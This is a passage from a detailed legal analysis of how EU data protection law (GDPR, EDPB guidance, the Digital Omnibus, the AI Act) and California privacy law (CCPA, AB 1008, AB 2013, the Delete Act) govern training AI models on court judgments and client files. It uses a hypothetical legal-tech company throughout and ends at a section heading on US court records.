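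The last condition requires work throughout the project. Before collection, the developer must set precise collection criteria, filter out sensitive data and exclude sites that by their nature contain such data. After collection, it must delete any remaining sensitive data as soon as it identifies them. It must also delete data when a person's request plausibly shows that they are sensitive. During development, it must test whether anyone can extract sensitive data from the model, and filter the outputs. Once the model is in use, the developer must keep monitoring its outputs and block new leaks.

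Search engines and AI developers both copy huge numbers of pages that other people wrote, but Google can quickly remove a link, whereas a developer cannot easily remove one page from a trained model. The EDPB warns against treating the ruling as a general exemption. The EDPB's four conditions also refer only to special category data, although the Court's judgment dealt with criminal data too, so a company that accidentally collects data about convictions has less guidance.

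The Californian company would struggle with the second and third conditions. It wants its tool to learn how courts reason about dismissal during sick leave, so it is partly looking for information about illnesses. It could also easily predict that the 30,000 employment judgments it downloads would contain health data.

A collection of commercial judgments would fit the conditions much better. Suppose that 3,000 of 60,000 such judgments mention someone's health, and the company's filter finds 95% of those 3,000. The remaining 150 are residual in the ordinary sense of the word, and the company could argue that it did not want them and could not reasonably have avoided them. For employment law, the company's best option is to use judgments from which the courts have already removed identities. If the company removed the names itself, that would not fully solve the problem, because it would already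 have processed health data by downloading the originals.

### The proposed exception for AI

The Digital Omnibus would add a similar idea to the GDPR as Article 9(2)(k). The Commission's version, as summarised in the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026), is an exception for developing and operating AI. It applies only if the controller does not aim to process special category data but some are residually processed anyway.

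A new Article 9(5) would require the controller to take measures against collecting sensitive data and to remove any it identified. If removal took disproportionate effort, the controller could keep the data but would have to prevent them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This is more lenient than the EDPB's reading of *GC and Others*, under which the EDPB expects the controller to delete the data from the dataset and to bear some resemblance to a search engine.

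The member governments narrowed the proposal in a revised Council draft from the first half of 2026, which excluded data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Under that draft, if a lawyer pasted a client's medical report into the company's tool, the company could not use this exception to train its next model on the report.

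In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, a collection of governments' comments, Latvia objected to the exception itself, arguing, as it had for Article 88c, that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology. It added that the exception could fragment the law. Denmark, by contrast, complained in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (June 2026) that it could see hardly any real simplification left for AI, and gave the changes to Article 9(2)(k) as one reason.

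The dispute matters less for legal text because both the Commission's version and the EDPB's guidance depend on the sensitive data being included unintentionally. In asylum, injury and family cases, the sensitive data is the subject of the document. An addition to Article 9 also would not authorise anyone to process criminal records, which fall under Article 10.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

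The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a narrower permission that does cover intentional use. Suppose the company wants to know whether its tool summarises the claims of Roma tenants less accurately than those of other tenants. It can't measure this without knowing which tenants are Roma, and that is special category data. (A comparison between men and women needs no such permission, because sex is not a special category.)

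As originally enacted, the Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It also had to restrict access to the data, withhold them from other parties, and delete them once it had corrected the bias. High-risk systems include tools that help judges research and apply the law, but generally not research tools for private lawyers, so the company could not have used this permission for its main product.

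On 29 June 2026, the Council adopted an amending regulation that extends the permission beyond providers of high-risk systems (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It had entered into force by the end of July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). It is separate from the part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR.

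The Commission proposed a lower threshold for how necessary the data must be, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The Council's negotiating position restored strict necessity, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. A developer would be wise to plan for the strict standard. The permission covers only finding and correcting bias, so the developer could perhaps justify a labelled test set of a few hundred tenancy cases, but not training on 100,000 judgments.

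### What counts as scientific research

Research is the most useful route for anyone who needs sensitive legal text on purpose. The GDPR does not define scientific research. Recital 159, part of the law's explanatory preamble, calls for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The EDPB adds that the term may not stretch beyond its common meaning, and its draft guidelines propose six factors:

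1. The work follows the systematic methods of its field and tests a hypothesis or, if it is exploratory, has a stated objective.
2. It meets the field's ethical standards.
3. Its results are verifiable, others can criticise its methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review, and the researchers share what they find.
4. Qualified researchers work independently, choosing their own questions and methods and deciding freely whether to publish.
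5. The work aims to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though it may have commercial aims too.
6. It could contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A project that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research. If it misses any, the controller must show why it should still qualify, and each missing factor makes that harder.

The table shows how the factors apply to three versions of the example project. In the first, the laboratory studies whether models trained on real judgments make fewer legal errors than models trained on invented ones. In the second, the company develops its summarising tool. In the third, the laboratory and the company jointly study why models misstate the outcome of employment cases.

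| Factor | Laboratory | Company | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Written plan with a hypothesis | Tests against product targets | Joint plan with a hypothesis |
| Ethics | University board reviews the plan | No outside review | University board reviews the plan |
| Verifiability | Published paper and test results | Results stay inside the company | Joint peer-reviewed paper |
| Independence | Researchers choose the questions | Managers choose them | Met if the company cannot block publication |
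| Aim | Knowledge about legal AI | Sales | Knowledge and sales |
| Contribution | Likely | Possible | Likely |

The laboratory qualifies, but university status alone is not enough. Its case would be weaker if it assembled documents for a client under a confidential contract.

The company probably does not qualify for the research rules, even if many of its engineers have doctorates. It resembles the retailer in the EDPB's example, which analyses customers' purchases to plan its marketing, although the company's engineers may well discover something new about language models. The company could improve its case by giving a research team freedom to publish and submitting the project to independent ethical review.

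The partnership closely follows another of the draft's examples, in which a start-up and a university faculty study bias in generative AI. They obtain outside funding and ethical approval and publish a peer-reviewed paper. The start-up may also use the results commercially.

CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank supported by companies, worries that factors such as peer review, publication and researcher independence could narrow the concept of research, which lawmakers deliberately made broad.

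CIPL's objection is strongest for industrial laboratories that do original work and keep it secret. Recital 159 seems to include them, but the third factor counts against them, even though the EDPB allows for trade secrets. A looser test might not change the outcome for a company that is mainly improving a product.

The Commission proposed its own definition of scientific research in the Digital Omnibus, but the Council's first draft dropped it. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). If the final law contains no definition, supervisory authorities will probably rely more on the six factors.

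### Reusing documents for research

Research status helps first with purpose limitation. The GDPR presumes that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. If a law firm gives the laboratory 500 injury files, neither has to show that training a model is compatible with pursuing the injury claims.

Both still need an Article 6 ground and an Article 9 exception. The EDPB thinks a controller can often keep its original ground if that ground was public interest or legitimate interest, but may need a new one if it relied on consent or a legal obligation. A private research body that relies on legitimate interest can give significant weight to the social value of research in the balancing test.

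If the laboratory collects judgments for research and later wants to license them to a software company, it must carry out the ordinary compatibility test, because the presumption of compatibility does not cover a change from research to commercial use.

This limits what the company can gain from the partnership. If the two organisations draft the research plan together, they may be joint controllers, even if only the laboratory handles the documents. They must then agree on who does what, and a person in the files can exercise their rights against either of them. The EDPB gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that takes part in a cancer study and later develops a drug alone, which makes it an independent controller for the drug project. The Californian company could likewise apply the partnership's published findings to its product, but it would need a new justification for training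 that product on the partnership's court judgments.

Preparing a dataset for a scientific project can count as research, and the EDPB includes extracting, filtering, labelling and anonymising the data. It also includes running a database for other researchers if the access conditions reflect the six factors. The laboratory may store personal data for longer than usual so that others can check its results, or for future projects in a defined field. "Automated summarising of judgments" would probably be specific enough, while "future research" would not.

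### The national law behind Article 9(2)(j)

Article 9(2)(j) is the research exception for special category data. It applies only through an EU or national law that is proportionate and provides specific safeguards. The EDPB lists examples of national laws from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and other countries, but did not assess them.

Whether a project is possible can depend on which country's law applies. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on special category data without consent if the processing is necessary and the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. That section does not mention criminal records, whereas Section 10 of Denmark's Data Protection Act covers both special category data and criminal-offence data, but only for studies of significant importance to society.

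A Danish laboratory could therefore look to one provision to process both Marant's depression and her colleague's conviction. A German laboratory would need separate authorisation for the conviction or have to remove it from the text. If no national law covers a laboratory's work, it can rely only on explicit consent or on data that people have manifestly made public, and neither suits a large collection of judgments.

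### Safeguards under Article 89

Article 89 requires safeguards for all research on personal data, whatever the legal ground. Under the EDPB's order of preference, the controller must use anonymised data if they would serve the research, and otherwise should pseudonymise the data. It may use text that directly identifies people only when this is strictly necessary and proportionate.

Using real names is as hard to justify in the laboratory's study of legal errors as in the company's summarising tool. A study of whether courts treat repeat litigants differently would need to link each person's cases, but a code such as "Claimant 4071" would do this as well as a name.

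Further safeguards depend on the risks. Large-scale use of special category data requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what could go wrong for people and how the controller will prevent it. The EDPB wants this analysis to include effects on relatives, so it should cover the effects on Marant's son. The EDPB also suggests an ethics committee, confidentiality duties, a contractual ban on re-identification, and a secure computing environment where researchers can work on files without downloading them. A secure environment seems almost essential for the 5,000 client files, since a single copied file could expose a whole family.

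### Limits on notices and deletion

According to the EDPB, notifying people individually about a research project may take disproportionate effort if a dataset covers many people whose contact details are largely out of date, if current details are hard to find, or if the data are more than about ten years old. A controller cannot cite the number of people as a reason if it can easily and lawfully obtain many of their addresses, for example from public registers. A laboratory in a country with official digital mailboxes might therefore have to write to people whom a laboratory elsewhere could inform through a public notice.

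A separate exemption applies if individual notices would seriously impair the research. The EDPB gives the example of a study of suspected child abuse reports, where the alleged abusers would object if they knew about it. The researchers may leave them uninformed but need strong safeguards, such as ethical approval and pseudonymisation. The laboratory could make a similar argument for some family files, but it would have to explain how notices would damage the study, and the cost of sending letters would not count.

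Under the research exception to the right to erasure in Article 17(3)(d) of the GDPR, a controller may refuse a request only if deletion is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB requires an assessment of each request and regards refusal as harder to justify when the dataset covers many people. If 200 claimants asked the laboratory to delete their judgments, deleting 0.2% of its 100,000 judgments would hardly affect the training. The laboratory would have a better argument for keeping a judgment in a test set of 50 cases on a rare point of law.

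The GDPR also limits the right to object to processing for research. The controller may refuse an objection if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB considers this possible for private researchers too, if their legitimate interest coincides with a public one. The controller must still consider the individual's circumstances. In one of the EDPB's examples, a person has a disease so rare that others could recognise them in pseudonymised data. The only pharmacist at Torvik hospital could similarly argue that her job makes her recognisable.

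### The Cambridge Law Corpus

The most detailed example of these rules in practice comes from the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 258,146 cases from 53 courts and tribunals, the oldest from the sixteenth century. CourtCorrect, a legal technology company, supplied the documents, and the researchers converted them into a uniform format. Legal experts also marked the outcomes of 638 cases so that others could train and test models to find case outcomes.

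Much of the corpus is sensitive. About 67,000 cases come from immigration and asylum bodies and about 53,000 from employment tribunals and the Employment Appeal Tribunal, together nearly half of the total. The corpus also contains 5,787 decisions from the criminal division of the Court of Appeal and more than 3,600 from family courts.

Östling and colleagues justify the project as research in the public interest, and the University of Cambridge gave it ethical approval. They did not notify the people in the cases, because finding them all would have been practically impossible and disproportionate, the cases were already public, and the corpus is only for research. They also argue that the law favors research in its rules on reusing data and processing sensitive categories of data.

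The paper cites Article 6 and three recitals for that last point. This is weak support for so many asylum cases, because Article 6 does not lift the prohibition in Article 9. Schedule 1 to the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 offers a firmer basis. Its research condition covers both special category and criminal-offence data, provided the research is in the public interest and has safeguards.

Only researchers at universities and other research institutions can apply for access to the corpus, and a faculty dean or equivalent must confirm that the planned work has ethical clearance. The Californian company could not obtain it by itself, even though a company supplied the documents. Users must follow UK data protection law as well as their own, and must promise not to do research that identifies people or organisations.

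Anyone can ask for the removal of a case or of particular information in it. The researchers promise to remove it immediately, and users must also guarantee to delete data on request. This is more generous than Article 17(3)(d) requires, because nobody has to show that the research can do without the case. But people who were not notified are unlikely to know that they can ask.

Östling and colleagues think substantial harm is unlikely because of these safeguards and because all the cases are available elsewhere. They also point to the British tradition of open justice, under which parties should expect courts to name them, with exceptions for some asylum seekers, victims of sexual offences and children. The ban on identifying people restricts what researchers do deliberately, but it offers less protection against a model that memorises a claimant's name and later reproduces it for a user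 who wasn't looking for it.

An EU laboratory could copy the access rules and the removal procedure almost unchanged, but keeping the names would be harder. Under the EDPB's draft, the laboratory would have to show that its research strictly needed them. It might be able to show this for a study of how judges cite precedents, since English lawyers refer to cases by the parties' names, but probably not for training a model to find the outcome of an asylum appeal.

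## Checking what California law allows

The CCPA does not treat public court records as personal information, so the Californian company could keep people's names in 100,000 American court judgments without giving any reason. An EU laboratory would struggle to justify keeping the names in that many judgments. The CCPA is much stricter about client files, and the company may often need people's consent to use them.

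### Which organisations the law covers

To see whether it exceeds the $26.625 million threshold, the company must look at its revenue for the preceding calendar year, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Revenue from anywhere in the world counts, including what the company earns through its Dublin office. The National Law Review quotes the Attorney General's view that limiting the test to Californian revenue would be inconsistent with the Act. The threshold is next due to be adjusted for inflation on 1 January 2027, under a provision reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, so a company just above or below it should check again then.

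Names in public American judgments do not count towards the separate threshold of 100,000 residents or households, because they are not personal information under California's privacy law.

Public universities and most non-profit organisations are exempt because they do not operate for the financial benefit of owners, so a for-profit university could be covered. A non-profit could also be covered if a covered business controls it, shares a brand with it and gives it consumers' information.

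An exempt university may still have duties when it receives personal information from a covered business. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations prohibit a third party from using such information without a contract that states the specific purpose and requires the protection required by the CCPA. A public university that received client files from a large San Francisco law firm would need such a contract to use them, even though the CCPA would not otherwise apply to its research.

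### What counts as publicly available

The definition of personal information is in section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) sets out in full because the bill would have amended it. The definition excludes publicly available information, which can be any of the following:

- information lawfully made available from federal, state or local government records
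- information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public
- information made available by someone to whom the person disclosed it, if the person did not restrict it to a specific audience

A separate exclusion covers truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern.

A published judgment of a federal court in San Francisco belongs in the first category. A sealed exhibit that someone leaked does not, because the court did not lawfully make it available. (The next section explains what American courts remove before publication.) As passed in 2018, the CCPA would have protected government records when they were used for a purpose incompatible with the one for which the government published them. Someone could then have argued that courts do not publish judgments to train commercial software. The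 Legislature deleted that condition in 2019, before the Act took effect.

If Ilse Marant had sued in that federal court, the CCPA would not protect information about her depression once the judgment was public. The CCPA's definition of sensitive personal information also excludes publicly available health information. Under the GDPR, the same information in the judgment would be special category data.

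A company would have a weak argument that the third category covers private correspondence. If a mother in a custody dispute passed on the father's emails, the company could argue that he never told her to keep them to herself, but an email to one person has a specific audience. Client files are even harder to fit into the category, because a client speaks to a lawyer in confidence. Senate Bill 435 would have deleted the category, but it stalled in committee on 13 August 2026.

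Inferences that a business draws from public records can be personal information even though the records themselves are not. Attorney General Rob Bonta took this position in a formal opinion in March 2022, which addressed inferences that businesses use to build profiles of people. Training a model to summarise eviction judgments creates no such profile, but a product that used them to score each tenant's reliability would, and tenants could ask to see their scores.

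### What counts as deidentified

The CCPA also excludes deidentified information, meaning information that a business cannot reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer anything about them. Removing names is not enough, because the business must also take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating the information with a person or household. It must publicly commit to keeping the information deidentified and not trying to reidentify it, except to test whether its deidentification method works. It must also bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions.

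The contractual condition makes open publication difficult. If the company put 5,000 deidentified client files on a website for anyone to download, it would have no contract with the people who took them.

Pseudonymised information remains personal information if the business can link it to the people it describes. A company that replaced every client's name with a number but kept the list matching numbers to names would still have to treat the files as personal information. The safest arrangement is for the law firm to deidentify the files before handing them over, so the company never receives personal information.

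### Notice and expected uses

A business that collects personal information directly from people must give them notice at or before the time of collection. The notice must list the categories of information, the purposes, whether the business sells or shares each category, and how long it will keep each one. For the company's lease review tool, a link to the notice beside the upload button would be enough. Without the notice, the company is not allowed to collect the information.

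California law does not require the company to notify the people in files it gets from a law firm, as long as it neither sells nor shares their information. The GDPR would normally require notice. Without it, these people may never learn that the company has their files, so the limits on what the company may do with those files matter more.

Those limits come from the rule on reasonable expectations, for which the regulations list five considerations:

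1. the relationship between the person and the business
2. the type and amount of information
3. where the information came from and how the business obtained it
4. how clearly the business disclosed its purpose
5. how apparent the involvement of other organisations was

For a client file, all five make AI training unexpected. The client has no relationship with the company and gave medical and financial details to a lawyer to win a case. Nobody mentioned training, and the client could not see that the company was involved.

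The company could try to show that training is compatible with the original context. The Act's business purposes include internal research for technological development and improving a business's own service, and the regulations make these purposes relevant to compatibility. But under the regulations, compatibility also depends on how strongly the new use is linked to what the person expected. Pursuing an injury claim has little to do with building a commercial language model, so the company would probably need consent.

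Consent under the CCPA must be specific and informed, so accepting broad terms of use that mention training among other things does not count. People can generally withdraw their consent. The client's consent would not cover a Californian witness or the other parent in a custody case, because each resident has separate rights. Although the CCPA usually allows collection until someone objects, it can therefore require a company to get consent from several people for a single file.

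The company has a stronger case for using a lease that a tenant uploads to the company's tool. Under the regulations, people may expect a business to use their information for the service they are using, but not necessarily for a different product. Using the lease to correct the tool's mistakes about termination clauses is close to the tenant's reason for uploading it, but using it to train a tenant-screening product is not.

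### Selling files and opting out

A company that trains its own model on information it already holds is not selling that information. But a law firm sells information if it gives the company that information for money or anything else of value, which could include a free subscription to the company's tool. In the CCPA, "sharing" means only disclosure for targeted advertising across different businesses, which rarely matters for a legal dataset.

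A firm that sells personal information must post a notice of the right to opt out, and the regulations prohibit it from selling information it collected while no notice was posted, unless the person consents. Few law firms have had reason to post such a notice, so this rule could stop many sales of old files. A covered firm that had posted no notice would need each Californian's consent to sell its closed 2019 files in 2026, even if nobody had ever opted out.

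By contrast, a business that knows a person is under 16 may not sell their information unless the child, or a parent if the child is under 13, agrees first. A custody file states the child's age, so the firm could not easily claim that it didn't know.

Many small firms fall below the CCPA's thresholds and so have none of these duties. The company still has its own duties as a recipient, because the Act counts buying or receiving information as collecting it. Professional secrecy, covered in a later section, applies to firms of any size.

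### Sensitive information and deletion

The right to limit the use of sensitive personal information does not cover information that a business processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a person, which is a large exception for AI training. A company that trains a model to summarise medical negligence files could argue that clients have no right to limit the training, because its purpose is to teach the model what a good summary looks like, not to infer whether a particular client is ill. Another exception covers improving a product that the business owns, if using the sensitive information is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

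Even if either exception applies, the company must still pass the reasonable expectations test, which is likely to be the greater obstacle for client files.

The right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request. A tenant who uploaded a lease can have it deleted, subject to exceptions such as those for legal claims and certain internal uses that people would reasonably expect. The right does not extend to the landlord named in the lease or to a client whose file came from a law firm.

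To comply, the company can erase the lease, deidentify it or reduce it to aggregate statistics. Deidentifying would let it keep the lease in its training set, perhaps with the names, address and rent replaced. It has 45 calendar days to respond and can extend this to 90 if it explains why. Copies in backups can stay until the company restores or next uses them.

### Improving a product with a client's data

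Legal software companies often handle documents on a law firm's behalf, which makes them service providers under the CCPA if they have the required contract. A service provider may use personal information it receives from a client internally to build or improve the services it provides to that client, even if the contract does not mention this use. It may not use the information to perform services for anyone else.

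The regulations give the example of an email marketing company. It can study how one client's customers respond to marketing emails to improve the service it offers everyone, but it cannot use that client's mailing list to send emails for another client.

Suppose a law firm uses the company's tool to summarise 2,000 leases. By the reasoning in the email example, the company could probably train the tool on those leases and offer the improved tool to all its customers, if the training is reasonably necessary and proportionate. If the improved model then reproduced a tenant's name and rent for another firm, the company would look much more like the marketer that reused the mailing list. The permission therefore seems to depend on whether the model learned the contents of the leases or only how to read them.

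The permission to use data to improve services does not cover an unrelated product, because the improvement must be to the services the client receives. The law firm can also forbid training in the contract, and its duty of confidentiality may require it to do so. If the contract lacks the terms that the regulations require, the company is not a service provider, and handing over the leases may count as a sale.

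### Which AI training needs a risk assessment

California regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 govern automated decisions about people and require businesses to assess certain risky activities before starting them. They cover much less AI training than the state's privacy agency first proposed. Its November 2024 draft would have required an assessment for training AI that could be used to operate generative models, including large language models. The final version omits this requirement, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) deleted the draft's definition of "artificial intelligence" as no longer necessary.

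The remaining rule on training applies when a business processes personal information that it intends to use to train either of these:

- automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about a person
- technology that recognises faces or emotions, verifies identity, or identifies or profiles people from their bodies

A significant decision is one to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Technology counts as automated decision-making technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. It does neither if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. "Intends to use" includes letting others use the technology for significant decisions or advertising it for that purpose.

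The rule therefore doesn't cover a tool that summarises employment judgments for lawyers. It does cover a tool trained on tenants' files that rejects rental applications by itself, and a tool trained on recorded witness interviews to detect nervousness.

The rule on training would not apply to a model trained only on public American eviction judgments, because the judgments contain no personal information as the CCPA defines it. A landlord covered by the CCPA would still need an assessment before using the model to reject rental applicants, because that decision would use information about them.

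A business must also make an assessment before selling personal information or processing sensitive personal information, and these requirements can apply indirectly to AI training. The 5,000 client files contain health details and private emails, so training even a harmless summarising tool on them appears to require an assessment.

The company could argue that it does not need an assessment, because section 1798.121 of the Civil Code treats sensitive information as ordinary personal information for the rest of the Act if a business does not use it to infer characteristics. But the company would be unwise to skip the assessment on that basis. The regulations give the example of a toy shop that collects children's names, addresses and birthdays to send them coupons. The shop needs an assessment because children's information is sensitive, even though the shop infers nothing from it.

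The assessment must state a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too general. It must also identify the minimum information needed, the approximate number of people affected, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. Under the regulations, the goal of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The company can reuse the data protection impact assessment it prepared under the GDPR if it adds anything else California requires.

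If work began before 2026 and continues, the business must assess it by 31 December 2027. Businesses must submit a summary of their 2026 and 2027 assessments, and an attestation that they completed them, by 1 April 2028, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full reports at any time, and the business must supply them within 30 days.

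From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people must tell them beforehand, explain on request how the technology affected them, and generally let them opt out or appeal to a human. These duties fall on the business that makes the decision. A developer that supplies such a tool to another business must give that business the facts it needs for its own risk assessment.

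### Personal information inside a model

Assembly Bill 1008 became law on 28 September 2024 (LegiScan, *CA AB1008*) and took effect at the start of 2025. It added a list of formats in which personal information can exist, including paper, video, compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information" (quoted by the law firm Willkie, 2024).

The amendment prevents a company from arguing that a model is only a set of numbers and so cannot contain personal information. If the lease review model can reproduce a tenant's name and rent, the tenant has a good argument that a deletion request covers the model as well as the uploaded file. The amendment does not specify how to delete a lease from a model.

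An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have gone further. It referred to the "model weights of artificial neural networks" (their parameters), whereas the final wording refers to systems and what they can output. A company could argue that a filter which blocks every name makes its system incapable of outputting personal information, even if the names remain in the parameters. That argument would be much weaker if the company published the parameters, since anyone could then run the model without the filter.

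The earlier version of AB 1008 would also have removed mass-scraped web data from what counts as publicly available information. Legislators dropped that provision, and this change matters more for legal datasets than anything they kept. Because the law still excludes public records from personal information, a model that repeats names from American judgments is not outputting personal information, however the company collected the judgments. AB 1008 mainly affects models trained on client files, private contracts and customers' uploads.

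### Disclosing datasets and buying them from brokers

Assembly Bill 2013, a separate law, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data if they make a system available to Californians. The summary must cover the sources of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information as the CCPA defines it. It must also cover data used for fine-tuning and testing. The law has no revenue threshold, so a developer too small for the CCPA may still have to comply.

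According to the law firm Perkins Coie, developers had until 1 January 2026 to publish the summary for systems released since the start of 2022. They must now publish it before releasing a new system or a substantial modification. The company would have to disclose that it used client files containing personal information, though not whose files they were. A law firm's clients might first learn from the summary that client files had been used.

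A company that buys a dataset of private information may be dealing with a data broker, a business that collects and sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Brokers must register with the state. The Delete Act requires them to honour deletion requests, which people submit once, through a state platform, to every registered broker. According to the text reproduced in Zwicky's *California Delete Act Exemptions* (2026), each broker has had to check the platform at least every 45 days since 1 August 2026. It must then delete all personal information related to the people who asked, or stop selling their information if it cannot verify a request.

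This goes beyond the ordinary right to deletion because it includes information the broker got from someone else. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) says revised regulations have widened the definition of a broker to include businesses that may not have thought of themselves as brokers. The Californian company could become a broker if it resold its client files to other developers. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 361, requires brokers to report whether they have sold people's information to a developer of generative AI, or shared it with one, in the past year.

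Deletion requests don't affect public judgments, since a broker need not delete information that is not personal information. Other datasets will shrink as people make requests, so two deliveries of the same product may differ. Anyone who compares two models trained on such a dataset should record which delivery each model used. The duty to delete falls on the broker, so a copy the company bought in July could still include someone the broker removed in August. The company should ask the seller to pass on deletions and agree in the contract to act on them.

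### Enforcement

California's published penalties give little guidance on training data because most concern opt-outs and tracking. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reports that Jam City settled for $1.4 million because its mobile games gave players no proper way to opt out of the sale of their information, and that Disney paid $2.75 million for failing to apply opt-outs across all of a customer's devices and streaming services. Another law firm, Coblentz (2026), describes a $1.1 million fine that the agency imposed on a youth sports media company in March 2026 over tracking on its website.

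In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, settled a more relevant case against Everalbum, a California company that stored people's photographs. The Commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and used their photographs to develop it. The settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those photographs. The Commission acted under a general law against deceptive practices, so even a legal software company below the CCPA's thresholds could be ordered to delete a model if it misled customers about training on their documents.

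Theft of the files could cost more than the fines. Some data breaches allow private lawsuits, and Orrick puts the maximum statutory damages for those at $799 per person per incident, as of 2025. If thieves took 5,000 files and each contained the qualifying information of one Californian, the maximum would be about $4 million. It could be higher if the files also contained such information about spouses, children or witnesses.

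### Five sources under both laws

The following table assumes, as before, that both laws apply to the company.

| Source | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judgment | **Restricted.** Publication does not remove protection, and the people named need not be European. The company needs a ground, and more for health data and convictions. | **Free to use.** The judgment is a federal government record, unless the court sealed it. |
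| Scraped EU judgment | **Restricted.** Legitimate interest may work if the company replaces names and adds safeguards, but sensitive facts need a separate exception. | **Usually no duties.** Few of the people are Californian residents. For those who are, the exclusion for "federal, state, or local" records may not cover a foreign court, so the company would need another exclusion. |
| Public company's contract, filed with the US securities regulator | **Lightly restricted.** Facts about the company are not personal data, but signatories' names and an executive's pay are. Legitimate interest is easier to show because the people appear in a professional role. | **Free to use.** The filing is a federal government record. A copy that came privately from one of the parties would not qualify on that basis. |
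| Client file | **Mostly prohibited without deidentification.** The firm and the company each need a ground, and health data and convictions need more. Product development is unlikely to qualify for the research rules. | **Consent usually needed.** Clients do not expect AI training. A covered firm that sells the file must also respect opt-outs. Deidentifying it first avoids these duties. |
| Purchased dataset | **Depends on the contents and their origin.** The seller's ground does not cover the buyer, which must justify its own use and check how the seller collected the data. | **Depends on the contents.** Public American records are free to use. Private information needs a contract with the seller and a use that people would expect, and a broker must delete people on request. |

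## Obtaining court decisions

The GDPR applies in both France and Germany, but a laboratory in the EU can download 100,000 French appeal judgments for free, while Germany's local courts publish very few of theirs. Every court system decides which judgments to publish and how much of each one the public may read. Data protection law has influenced how much the public may read much more than which judgments are published.

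### Which judgments courts publish

German courts largely decide which of their judgments to publish. The Federal Administrative Court held in 1997 that courts have a public duty to publish their decisions, but only those likely to interest the public. The highest federal courts now put most of their reasoned decisions online, but local and regional courts, which decide far more cases, publish few. Hanjo Hamann, a German legal scholar, estimated in *JuristenZeitung* in 2021 that German courts publish less than 1% of their decisions.

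In the Netherlands, the highest courts publish nearly all their decisions, while the lower courts follow written criteria that favour serious crimes and cases with media attention. Around 2021, the Dutch judiciary said it published about 5% of its decisions and planned to publish much more. Dutch courts replace the parties' names with their roles, such as "claimant", but leave in the names of judges and lawyers.

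Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court also removes the parties' names, and it publishes almost all its final decisions. Practice in the cantons varies. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), a study of French judges examined below, lists a research dataset of 85,000 Swiss federal cases.

British courts normally name the parties. Many judges give their decisions orally, and often nobody transcribes them, so there is no reliable figure for the share that reaches the public. The National Archives has run a free official service, Find Case Law, since 2022. Its standard licence does not cover computational analysis of the whole collection, so an AI developer must apply for a separate one.

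The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg publishes all its judgments and names the applicants unless it grants them anonymity. It does not publish the short decisions in which single judges reject most applications. The largest dataset of its cases in Zambrano's list has about 20,000.

### Near-complete publication in France

France also used to publish only a selection of its judgments. A 2016 law required courts to put all judgments online for free, after assessing the risk that readers could re-identify the people involved. In 2019 Parliament replaced that assessment with a simpler rule, now in Article L.111-13 of the Code of Judicial Organisation, that courts must remove the names of parties and third parties before publication. The judge can also order the removal of other details that would threaten someone's safety or privacy.

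If a French court had decided Ilse Marant's case, the published version would omit her name and her psychiatrist's. It would keep the names of the judge and the lawyer. It would also keep the phrase "the only pharmacist at Torvik hospital", unless the judge ordered its removal.

*Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025), a working group's report to the justice minister, counted nearly 1.3 million decisions on Judilibre, the free database of France's highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation. About 550,000 came from that court, 500,000 from the civil side of the appeal courts, 225,000 from ordinary first-instance courts and just over 10,000 from commercial courts. The group expected courts to eventually add almost 2 million a year. Final criminal judgments given in public were due to be added by the end of 2026.

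The lower courts have only recently joined. According to the textbook *Les institutions judiciaires*, the appeal courts had to start in April 2022, the commercial courts at the end of 2024, and the ordinary first-instance and employment courts in September 2025. The first-instance courts' 225,000 decisions are therefore still a small part of their work. Those courts closed 1.4 million civil cases in 2025 alone, although some ended without a judgment, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Justice civile et commerciale* (2026).

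Disputes with public authorities go to separate administrative courts, which publish their decisions on their own platform. *French Administrative Courts Analytics*, an analysis by the programmer ddonatien, counts 768,454 decisions from 41 of these courts between 2022 and 2026.

### Names, fees and sealed files in the United States

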